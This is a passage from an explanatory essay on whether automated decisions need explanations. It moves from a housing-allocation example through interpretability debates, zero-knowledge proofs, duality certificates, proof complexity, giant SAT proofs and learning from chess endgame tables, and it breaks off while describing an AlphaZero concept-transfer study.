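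The same test works on letters from a housing office. The office could tell Ana "Our system chose the allocation that best meets everyone's needs" whichever flat she got, so that sentence can't explain why she got flat 2 and not flat 1. It could write "Moving you to flat 1 would take 4 points from the others" only to someone for whom this was supposed to be true. The claim might still be false, and Ana can't find out without seeing Ben's and Cleo's scores or hearing from someone she trusts who has checked them.

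## The view that a checked result needs no explanation

Suppose an auditor whom Ana trusts reads all nine scores, works out the six totals and tells her that no total beats 20. Ana now knows that 2-1-3 is the best assignment, although she hasn't seen the other applicants' scores and can't say what puts flat 2 ahead. On the fifth view, she needs nothing more, because people have a claim to reliable and fair decisions, and an explanation is worth having only if it helps produce such decisions.

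### Explanation as a means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued along these lines in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She objects that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when researchers propose interpretable algorithms as the solution to machine learning's "black box problem". The problem, as researchers often describe it, is that nobody can follow how a large network gets from its input to its output. Krishnan points out that making an algorithm understandable could mean explaining its output, its inner workings or the grounds for accepting its output, and an account of the inner workings needn't supply the grounds. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, repeats her comparison with somebody who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

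Krishnan also points out that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as knowing that an output is justified or that a system doesn't discriminate. Interpretability is one possible solution, and treating its absence as the problem rules out the others in advance. For example, an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing a lender's refusals across groups, without examining how the model works. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

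Her argument applies quite well to Ana's case. If Ana worries that the office made a mistake, a recount will reassure her more than an explanation would, since people can write plausible explanations of wrong results.

Explaining decisions also takes time. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, remark that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They find that society demands an explanation only when the decision affects somebody else, there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. A successful check of the auditor's arithmetic gives less reason to suspect an error, but it doesn't remove other grounds for suspicion they list, such as a decision-maker who used forbidden information, left out something essential or stood to gain from the result.

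### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London defended opaque medical AI by comparing it with ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes his conclusion that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. Explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later disproved the theory.

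London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is patchy. He would restrict each AI system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. He regards a blanket preference for simpler models, without evidence of some compensating benefit, as a lethal prejudice, because patients may die from errors that a more accurate model would have avoided.

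His critics dispute both the comparison and the charge:

- *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* replies that AI is less like a drug than like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because they need to know how it can fail.
- *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity* records the reply that drug trials carry over to new settings better than trials of machine learning, whose performance can drop severely in another hospital in the same city.
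- *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* suggests that preferring accurate black boxes to less accurate but interpretable systems may itself be a lethal prejudice.

The point about new settings affects the scores but hardly affects exhaustive search, because addition works the same way everywhere. If the office had used a trained model to predict how well each flat would suit each applicant, somebody would have to test those predictions, because the recount doesn't check them.

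A bigger difference between Ana's case and London's is that a diagnosis is accurate if the patient has the disease, whereas Ana's allocation can be accurate only in the sense that the office added up the scores correctly. No clinical trial could show that adding up scores is the right way to share out flats. *“Just” accuracy?* accordingly argues that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI allocates scarce medical resources, even though it finds London's reflections on medical knowledge very relevant.

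### Reasons for trust outside the algorithm

London's argument needs some account of why a good record justifies belief. One account from epistemology is *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, a person with good eyesight can know that a bus is coming without knowing any optics.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations whose workings nobody can follow in full. They list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, tests of whether results hold when the set-up changes, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory, which he calls *computational reliabilism*, to machine learning and other algorithms used in science. He contrasts it with approaches that try to justify an output by showing what happens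 inside the algorithm. His indicators of reliability can lie outside the algorithm. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), they include the social processes by which different communities come to accept an algorithm and its outputs.

A program's good record and a check of its result are different kinds of evidence. If the office's program had been right in 99 allocations out of 100, Ana would have good reason to believe the next result, but hers might still be the one it got wrong. The auditor's recount rules that out because it checks her own case. With twenty applicants, though, the auditor would need a program too, and Ana would be relying on that program's record. Most checks of large searches probably combine the two kinds of evidence in this way.

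Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, think people already adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so. They argue that in some high-stakes areas, reliabilism leaves out a second, moral kind of justification. A reliable program can justify Ana's belief that 2-1-3 has the highest total without justifying a decision to move her into flat 2.

### Explanations that are worse than none

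Another argument for the view is that the available explanations are often bad. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) examines the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model built to imitate it. This produces a *post-hoc explanation*, an account generated after a decision by something other than the process that made the decision.

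In an invented example, a law school predicts which applicants will do well from two numbers, their undergraduate grade average (out of 4) and their admissions test score (out of 180). A neural network separates the applicants it would admit from the rest by a curve on a graph. To explain a rejection, a second program draws a straight line that follows the curve closely near the middle of the graph, around a test score of 165 and a grade average of 3.6. At a test score of 175, the line suggests that a grade average of about 3.0 would be enough, but the network requires about 3.4. An applicant who relied on the explanation could reapply and be rejected again.

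Some popular methods draw a separate line for each applicant, but then two rejected applicants may receive contradictory explanations. Babic and Cohen compare such methods to a clerk who notices, after a morning of parole hearings, that every prisoner the judge released had a high-school equivalency diploma. The clerk tells a man without one that this is why the judge refused him. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas. If all the released prisoners had happened to wear blue T-shirts, the clerk's method would have supported that reason equally well.

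So these explanations may neither guide people's actions nor give them the actual reasons. Silence would be better than the clerk's answer, but Babic and Cohen instead want developers to start with an interpretable model, one simple enough for an ordinary person to see what each input contributes. Developers would use an opaque model only if there is evidence that it would be more suitable. In Babic and Cohen's invented data, a straight line misclassifies 9 of 150 applicants and the network misclassifies 6. Sometimes an interpretable model is just as accurate. They cite a three-rule model that matched the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, on data from one Florida county. For organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy to be able to see the reasons.

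The housing office has the nine scores and the rule, so it can already see its reasons. Babic and Cohen's criticism of post-hoc explanations therefore doesn't justify telling Ana nothing.

Three years later, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) moved closer to the fifth view in *Justifiability and AI*. They hold that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and somebody can justify its decisions. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding a model isn't enough to make people trust it, either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program that ranks patients for kidneys by fair criteria, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anybody who understands this program will stop trusting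 it.

Babic and colleagues distinguish the reasons that move someone to decide from the reasons that count in favour of the decision. An appeal judge normally assesses the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion without asking what privately moved the judge. Similarly, a patient low in the kidney queue has a right to a justification, and Babic and colleagues think that people, not programs, should supply it. Those people might cite how urgently each patient needs a kidney and how likely each transplant is to succeed. This version of the view doesn't require an explanation of the process, but it does require a justification, so a technical check alone would not satisfy it.

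### Becoming certain without learning why

Cryptographers have shown how completely conviction can come apart from reasons. Suppose a housing officer shows Ana two unmarked cards painted white and says that they are different shades. To Ana they look identical. She can test the claim without learning anything about the shades:

1. She holds up one card in each hand, then puts both behind her back.
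2. She secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the cards, and if it lands tails, she leaves them as they were.
3. She holds them up again, and the officer says whether she swapped them.
4. They repeat this 20 times.

If the officer can see a difference, he will be right every time. If there is no difference, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, Ana can be almost certain that the shades differ, but she still has no idea which card is darker.

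This is an *interactive proof*, an exchange in which a prover can convince a checker of a true claim but will almost certainly fail with a false one, whatever the prover tries. It is also a *zero-knowledge* proof, because Ana learns nothing except that the claim is true. She knew before each answer whether she had swapped the cards, so she could have written out the whole exchange herself. Her notes wouldn't convince Ben, who would know that she could have made them up.

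Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced both ideas in 1985. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon showed that, given secure encryption, a zero-knowledge proof exists for any claim with a written proof that a computer can check quickly. "No assignment beats 20" is such a claim. The office could therefore put the nine scores in the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes and prove to Ana that 2-1-3 is best for the scores inside, without opening Ben's or Cleo's. She would no longer need an auditor.

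Interactive proofs can also establish results for which nobody knows a short written proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who wins many board games when the number of moves is limited. The prover may have to do an enormous amount of computing, but the checker doesn't. The checker could become almost certain that a position is lost without seeing why any particular move fails.

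The officer's 20 answers support a belief without explaining why it is true, just as a barometer reading gives people reason to expect a storm without explaining what causes it. Someone who holds the fifth view can accept this and still ask what Ana is missing that she is entitled to.

### Planning and putting one's case

Kate Vredenburgh answers, in her 2022 article on the right to explanation, that people need explanations for what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. They must be able to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. They need to know the rules before a decision so they can plan, and afterwards they need to know how the rules led to the result so they can find mistakes and hold somebody responsible.

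The typing error from earlier in Ana's story shows why a proof may not be enough. With Ben's score for flat 2 wrongly entered as 9, the office could still have proved to him that 1-2-3 was best for the scores in its sealed envelopes. He would have moved into a flat that suits him badly, with no way of knowing that the error was the reason.

An auditor who checked the file as well as the sums would catch a typing error only if the correct score were written down somewhere. Suppose the office had scored flat 2 highly for Ben because it is close to his work, and nobody had recorded that he can't manage its stairs. The file would match every document the auditor could find. Ben is the person most likely to notice the problem, but he can object only if he learns that the score exists and that the result depended on it.

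Vredenburgh's argument for a right to know the rules and the facts an institution has used is convincing, but it gives less support to a right to know why 2-1-3 is best. Ben could correct his score after seeing his own row of the table and a sentence about maximizing the total, without being told why the other five assignments are worse. Ana needs more if she wants to plan, because her chance of getting flat 1 in another round depends on who else applies.

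### A correct solution to the wrong problem

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who write about law and technology, argued in 2018 that people can know exactly which rules a model follows and still be unable to tell whether the rules are sensible. To judge the rules, they argued, people also need an explanation of how the developers built the model, including what the developers chose to predict and why. Checking a result can't reveal a badly chosen objective, because the checker measures the result against that same objective.

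Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home might have sent home the patients in most danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct how it handled asthma.

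London denies that the network in this case was biased, since it correctly predicted who would die given standard care. He proposes approving a system only for the decisions on which people have tested it. That would have prevented the harm if somebody noticed the difference between predicting deaths and deciding who needs treatment. The researchers noticed it because a simpler model trained on the same data contained a readable rule about asthma.

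Tests of outcomes can show that an objective is doing harm, even without an explanation of how the model works. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients to whom the program had given the same score, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. To learn why, however, they had to know the program's objective. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Someone has to disclose the objective before anyone can propose a better one.

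### Which questions a check can settle

Checking helps more with Ana's question about optimality than with her other two. It establishes that 2-1-3 is best, which may be all she wants to know if she asked because she suspected a mistake. If she wants to know what puts flat 2 ahead, the auditor's confirmation won't help, and she is in the same position as with the painted cards.

Checking the result does not show how the decision was made. The recount would come out the same if an officer had picked 2-1-3 as a favour to Ben and never run the program. An auditor could also inspect the program's records, but that would be testing somebody's account of what the computer did, and Ana would need to hear that account to have her answer.

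Checking the arithmetic cannot answer the justification question. If the office had chosen to raise the lowest score instead, an auditor could have confirmed 3-1-2 just as rigorously, and Ana could not learn from either proof which objective the office should have used.

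## When the outcome of a search has a short proof

The auditor confirmed Ana's result by repeating the search, which takes a minute for three applicants. For twenty, a computer that scored a billion assignments a second would need about 77 years. If every such result had a much shorter proof, that proof could always replace "every alternative scored lower" as the explanation. Ana's result has a short proof, as does the best way of sharing out any number of flats. The results of many other searches probably don't, though mathematicians have proved this only for certain kinds of reasoning.

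### Six numbers instead of a search

Suppose the office invents a price for each flat, which nobody pays, and a value for each applicant. Each cell below gives the applicant's value plus the flat's price, with the real score in brackets.

| | Flat 1 (price 3) | Flat 2 (price 1) | Flat 3 (price 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (value 7) | 10 (9) | 8 (8) | 7 (5) |
| Ben (value 5) | 8 (8) | 6 (4) | 5 (3) |
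| Cleo (value 4) | 7 (6) | 5 (5) | 4 (4) |

These six numbers prove that 2-1-3 is best:

1. In every cell, the sum is at least as high as the score.
2. An assignment uses each applicant once and each flat once, so the sums in its three cells always come to 7 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 20.
3. The scores in those cells therefore can't total more than 20.
4. The scores for 2-1-3 total exactly 20, so no assignment beats it.

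Such numbers are a *certificate*, information that lets someone check a result without repeating the search. For twenty applicants and twenty flats, the certificate has forty numbers. A patient person could check them in an afternoon with 400 comparisons and one long addition, whereas the full list has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> totals.

The table also shows how far each assignment falls short of 20. Ana's score for flat 1 is 1 below the sum in its cell, and Ben's score for flat 2 is 2 below. Assignment 1-2-3 uses both cells, so it totals 20 − 1 − 2 = 17.

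### Why suitable prices always exist

Prices like these exist for any table of scores because of a theorem about linear programming, which finds the best value of a weighted sum when the constraints are also weighted sums. To put the housing problem in this form, let *x<sub>ij</sub>* be the share of flat *j* that goes to applicant *i*, and let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be the score. The office wants to

maximize Σ *s<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>ij</sub>*,

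where no share is negative, each applicant's shares add up to 1, and each flat's shares add up to 1. Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*. Here the dual is to choose values *u<sub>i</sub>* and prices *p<sub>j</sub>* that

minimize Σ *u<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *p<sub>j</sub>*,

where *u<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *s<sub>ij</sub>* for every applicant and flat.

By the argument above, any permitted values and prices set a ceiling on the total. The *duality theorem*, which John von Neumann worked out in 1947, shows that the lowest such ceiling equals the highest total. Reaching that total never requires giving somebody half of one flat and half of another, because any such division is a weighted average of whole assignments, so its total can't exceed that of the best one.

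The earlier comparison with Cleo in effect used her scores of 6, 5 and 4 as prices, with values of 3, 2 and 0 for the applicants. Not every table has an applicant whose scores work as prices, but the theorem guarantees that the office can construct a list of prices that work.

The office can also find the prices quickly. A method that Harold Kuhn published in 1955 produces the best assignment and the prices together, and in modern versions the number of steps grows only with the cube of the number of applicants. An office that compares all the assignments therefore does so because it lacks a better method, a possibility that Bedau allowed for.

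### Whether the prices explain anything

At these prices, no applicant would get a higher score minus price from a different flat. For Ana, the differences are 6, 7 and 5 for flats 1, 2 and 3. The office can tell her that flat 1 suits her 1 point better than flat 2, but its price is 2 points higher. She can confirm this without seeing anyone else's scores. If Ben and Cleo also check their own rows and find no better difference, the three checks together prove that 2-1-3 is best. Ana also learns something from the prices about the competition for each flat, which a zero-knowledge proof would not reveal.

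But she may then ask why flat 1 costs 3. It doesn't have to, because prices of 5, 3 and 0, with values of 5, 3 and 4, prove the same result. So the price of 3 can't be the reason she isn't in flat 1.

Prices of 2, 1 and 0 also work, and each equals the number of points the other two applicants lose because that flat's tenant applied. If Ben had not applied, Ana and Cleo could have had 14 points between them instead of 12, which is a loss of 2, the price of his flat. Ana's application lowers the others' total by 1 point, and Cleo's doesn't lower it. The lowest prices that work always equal this loss. But they leave Ana with a tie, since 9 − 2 and 8 − 1 are both 7, so on their own they don't show why she got flat 2 and not flat 1.

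The prices always prove the result, but they explain it to Ana only if someone can also tell her what they measure. That would be harder with twenty flats, because each price could depend on hundreds of scores she hasn't seen.

### When prices leave a gap

In many decisions, unlike the sharing out of flats, ruling out fractions changes the best possible outcome, and the lowest ceiling can then be higher than that outcome. For example, if three patients have incompatible donors and any two of the patients could swap donors, a hospital that does only two-way swaps can carry out only one swap. A certificate like Ana's would give each patient a number so that any two add up to at least 1. The lowest possible total is 1.5, with 0.5 for each patient.

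Swaps come in whole numbers, so a ceiling of 1.5 still proves that at most one swap is possible. But with thirty separate groups like this, the ceiling is 45 and the true maximum is 30. Proving that maximum requires the additional fact that each group of three allows only one swap. Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that facts of this kind are always enough for two-way swaps. Nobody knows a manageable set of such facts for programmes that also allow three-way exchanges. Solvers for those programmes typically split the problem into cases and calculate a ceiling for each, which brings back the exhaustive search.

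### Finding an option and ruling one out

If somebody doubts that any assignment can reach 20, the office can show them 2-1-3. The proof that nothing reaches 21 is comparably short only because of the prices. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. *coNP* is the class for which every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square. The question "Does any assignment beat 20?" belongs to both classes.

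Many harder questions are in NP but probably not in coNP. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If such a group exists, a list of the 300 names proves it, and checking the list takes 44,850 look-ups. If none exists, nobody knows a way to establish that significantly faster than trying every group, or a short certificate that would let others verify it without repeating the search. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one. If any of them had short certificates for every "no", they all would, and NP would equal coNP.

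Few researchers expect NP and coNP to be equal, but nobody has ruled it out. A proof that they differ would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that the P versus NP problem was still open and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

Related beliefs have already turned out to be false. One concerned *satisfiability*, or SAT, the task of setting *n* on-off switches to meet a list of rules, each of which requires at least one of a few named switches to be in a given position. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible settings. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed must grow exponentially with *n* even when each rule names only three switches. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose time grows more slowly,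 and OpenAI announced a similar result the same month. When such a method finds no solution, the record of its run proves that none exists, and for large enough *n* that record is far shorter than a list of all the settings.

A "large enough" input is too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses.

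All of this concerns the hardest cases of each size. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ even if programs for solving SAT work well on the problems people care about. An office therefore can't excuse a long answer by saying that its problem belongs to a hard class, because its particular case may be easy.

### Four people in three flats

Mathematicians have proved that long proofs are unavoidable in some kinds of reasoning. A standard example is the *pigeonhole principle*, which states that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. For instance, four applicants can't each have their own flat if there are only three.

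Most SAT solvers reason by *resolution*. They work with *clauses*, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or", and from "A or B" and "not A or C" they infer "B or C". If they reach a clause with no alternatives, the original clauses can't all be true. Suppose Ana and Ben must both be given the same flat, but they can't share it. The clauses are "Ana has it", "Ben has it" and "Ana doesn't have it or Ben doesn't have it". Combining the first and third gives "Ben doesn't have it", and combining that with "Ben has it" leaves a clause with no alternatives.

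The obvious resolution proof for *n* flats takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, multiplied by some power of *n*. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the principle has exponential length, and according to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, he showed that the obvious proof is almost as short as possible.

A person can give a much shorter argument:

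1. Suppose four applicants each had one of three flats to themselves.
2. The fourth applicant leaves. If somebody else is in flat 3, that person moves into the flat the fourth applicant has just left.
3. Three applicants now have flats 1 and 2, with nobody sharing.
4. The same step again leaves two applicants in one flat with nobody sharing, which is impossible.

Each round introduces a new arrangement, and the proof needs new terms to describe who lives where in it. Resolution has no rule for introducing terms. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow used a system that has one, and their proof's length grows only like a power of *n*. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) records that Samuel Buss later found proofs of modest length without new terms, though he still proved intermediate results and reused them.

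Weaker systems again need enormous proofs. *On small-depth Frege proofs for PHP* (2024) shows that proofs of a grid version of the pigeonhole principle must be exponentially long when "and" and "or" can be nested only to a limited depth, though the bound weakens as the limit rises. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, allowed resolution to use statements about whether sums are odd or even. With substantial help from Claude and GPT models, he proved that it still needs exponentially long proofs for a version that numbers the holes in binary. By contrast, Rebola-Pardo (2023), in *Even shorter proofs without new variables*, devised rules for SAT solvers that shorten proofs of the principle without adding variables.

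This weakens the argument that the length of the shortest derivation depends only on the problem, since it also depends on the permitted rules. Where a program's shortest proof has a billion steps, a person who is allowed to use a counting argument may be able to prove the same result in one sentence.

### Chess on larger boards

The number of possible moves does not by itself explain the length of chess tables. Fraenkel (2006) gives the counterexample of nim, which can have more moves than chess but has a very easy winning strategy. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

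The player to move loses if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column contains an even number of 1s. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6, for example, are 011, 101 and 110, and each column contains two 1s. Any move changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the opponent can always make every column even again. This one-sentence argument replaces the list of losing moves for heaps of any size.

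Fraenkel argues that chess is unlikely to have a comparable strategy. In 1981 he and David Lichtenstein proved that generalised chess, played on an *n* × *n* board with more pieces, is *complete for exponential time*. This means that a computer can solve it in exponential time and can quickly translate any other problem solvable in exponential time into a chess position. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so generalised chess does too, whether or not P equals NP. Therefore, no rule can quickly identify the won positions on boards of every size.

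The theorem doesn't rule out short certificates for those positions, but there is no obvious one for a win, because White needs a reply to everything Black might do. If every won position had a short certificate, NP would contain every problem that computers can solve in exponential time, which researchers consider very unlikely.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to ordinary chess, because an 8 × 8 board has a fixed number of positions and a finite table covers them all. Manurung points out in *Computational Intractability of Fischer Random Chess* that the general problem is about arbitrary legal positions, not games from a particular starting line-up. The theorem doesn't rule out a short reason for one ending, such as Black's two losing moves from c8, or useful rules that players might learn from the tables.

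### A proof of 200 terabytes

In the three numbers 3, 4 and 5, the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue without any such *Pythagorean triple* being all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they can't. A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second. For the numbers up to 7,825, there is none. They proved this as follows:

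1. A program of 19 lines wrote two clauses for each triple, requiring at least one red number and at least one blue one.
2. They dropped any triple containing a number that occurs in no other, because that number can take whichever colour is needed. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. They also made 2,520 red, since swapping the two colours throughout makes no difference.
3. A program split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of some numbers in each.
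4. A SAT solver split these into billions of smaller cases, showed that each was impossible and recorded its deductions.
5. A separate program checked the deductions and confirmed that the cases covered every possibility.

The solving took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores, and the checking took another 16,000 hours. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases, which anyone can use to regenerate the proof.

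According to *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), such a proof consists essentially of the clauses the solver deduced, in order, ending with the empty clause. Heule and colleagues call proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

Yet they also give a short reason why the colouring breaks down at 7,825. In every valid colouring up to 7,824 with 2,520 red, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are red, and 625 and 7,800 are blue. Since 5,180<sup>2</sup> + 5,865<sup>2</sup> = 7,825<sup>2</sup>, 7,825 can't be red, and since 625<sup>2</sup> + 7,800<sup>2</sup> = 7,825<sup>2</sup>, it can't be blue. This is a good answer for somebody who asks why 7,825 can't be coloured, but only a computation shows that the other four numbers must have those colours.

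*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) rechecked the Pythagorean triples result with a program that had been proved correct, using a more detailed version of the proof that filled 389 terabytes. In 2017 Heule proved that the numbers from 1 to 161 can't be divided into five groups without some group containing a solution of *a* + *b* = *c*. That proof takes up two petabytes, about ten times as much as the original proof for Pythagorean triples.

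Storage is no longer the main obstacle. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) presents a tool that checks a certificate while the solver is still producing it, so nobody has to store the whole file. It turns the result into a theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check.

Splitting the search can also keep certificates manageable. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) deals with a conjecture by Václav Chvátal about the largest collection of overlapping sets that can be chosen from certain families. For sets drawn from eight elements, an earlier team had estimated that the certificate from a single run would exceed a terabyte. The new method divided the problem into 38 parts and produced a certificate for each. Producing the certificates roughly doubled the computation needed for the search, but checking them all took 33 minutes of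 processor time.

The size of these files is a poor guide to a result's depth. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. At a hundred characters a line, that is under two gigabytes, or roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of the proof about Pythagorean triples.

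### A new idea in place of a larger search

Heule and colleagues asked whether their theorem has a proof that people could read, or whether their enormous division into cases is the best possible. Their proof doesn't settle this, because a solver records whatever proof it finds rather than searching for the shortest one.

An idea can replace a search, as happened with a problem about colouring the plane. The problem is to find the fewest colours that can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four colours aren't enough by constructing a network of 1,581 points that needs five, and others later reduced it to 509 points. In 2026 OpenAI announced that five colours aren't enough either. Its model had proved that any colouring with five colours could be turned into a more orderly one, and that no such orderly colouring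 exists. When the result was announced, Gasarch (2026) assumed in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that the model had searched for a larger network.

A proof that needs no search may still be hard for people to understand. On the same occasion, OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods do, unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, but she thought there might be another proof based on a more natural construction.

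## Whether people can learn the reasons behind what machines find

A short proof is useful to Ana only if she can follow it, but a search with no short proof may still teach people something they can use. The longest record of people trying to learn from such searches comes from chess endings, because players have been able to study complete tables of correct answers since the 1970s.

### A grandmaster against a table

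In the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen nearly always wins, and strong players used to consider the win routine. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson gave his chess program Belle a complete table of this ending, and the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat it with the queen. With perfect play, the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. Browne had 50, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

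Browne failed the first time, conceding a draw after 45 moves, according to *Browne v Belle* by the chess blogger DavidMMIX. Belle kept moving its rook away from its king, which textbooks advised defenders not to do. Browne studied the ending, tried again from another position and won the rook on his 50th move. DavidMMIX points out that the last 16 moves of the win repeat a single device, *zugzwang*, in which a player would be safe if they could pass but must make a move that loses something.

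Browne had therefore learned a reason that he could use again. It was enough for him to win, but he did not match the table and took at least 19 moves more than he needed.

### Knowledge that fits in a person's head

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, thought that people should demand more from machines than correct answers. He argued that a machine's knowledge has to fit within what he called the *human window*, the limits of human memory and calculation. People can remember a fair number of patterns and calculate a few moves ahead. A program that stores little knowledge but calculates millions of positions is outside the window, and so is a table that needs no calculation but has billions of entries.

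A beginner can learn in a minute a chess rule for telling whether a king can catch a pawn. Suppose White has a pawn on a4, four moves from becoming a queen, and White's king is too far away to help. The rule uses the square with corners on a4, a8, e8 and e4. If it is Black's turn and Black's king can step into that square, it can catch the pawn. A king on f4 can therefore catch it, but a king on g4 can't. Searching every line of play gives the same answer for both positions.

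Michie's *ultra-strong* criterion, proposed in 1988, requires a program that learns to teach people what it has found, and those people must then do better than people who studied the same data without its help.

John Roycroft, an English specialist in chess endings, worked with Michie's group on a much harder case, two bishops against a knight. Textbooks had claimed since 1851 that the knight could hold a draw from a square near the corner. Thompson's table showed in 1983 that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take 66 moves. Roycroft tried to master the ending from the computed data but did not succeed, even though it held the right move for every position. Michie's group called such subjects *ultra-complex domains*, meaning that either no effective human concepts for them exist or experts can't construct them.

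We can't tell from one man's failure which of those it was, or whether a better teacher would have helped. The grandmaster John Nunn was more successful. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books that drew on more than twenty of Thompson's tables, and at the end of the last one he was confident that people would keep finding more human-friendly ways to explain endings.

Others tried to make programs extract the rules. Around 1980 Ross Quinlan's program ID3 turned data on rook against knight endgames into *decision trees*, which classify a position through a series of simple questions. The trees classified positions correctly, but chess players could make little sense of them. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, got more readable trees by having an expert first divide the problem into parts, which required the expert to already have some of the concepts.

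Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, automated the division. Their method splits an ending such as queen against rook into stages with different objectives and learns a separate formula for judging positions in each stage. They wanted strategies that would reach these objectives reliably, as a human expert does. Like Browne, they accepted some extra moves in exchange for a plan that people could follow.

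*Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) computed an endgame table for positions with up to four pieces in a Chinese board game, then condensed it into a decision tree that takes up less memory. That is useful to a programmer, but a tree can be far smaller than the table and still have too many branches for anybody to learn.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The most ambitious attempt to teach people what a machine has found used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves using a neural network and a partial search, so its moves are very strong but, unlike those from a tablebase, have not been proved best.

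*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many familiar human concepts in the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
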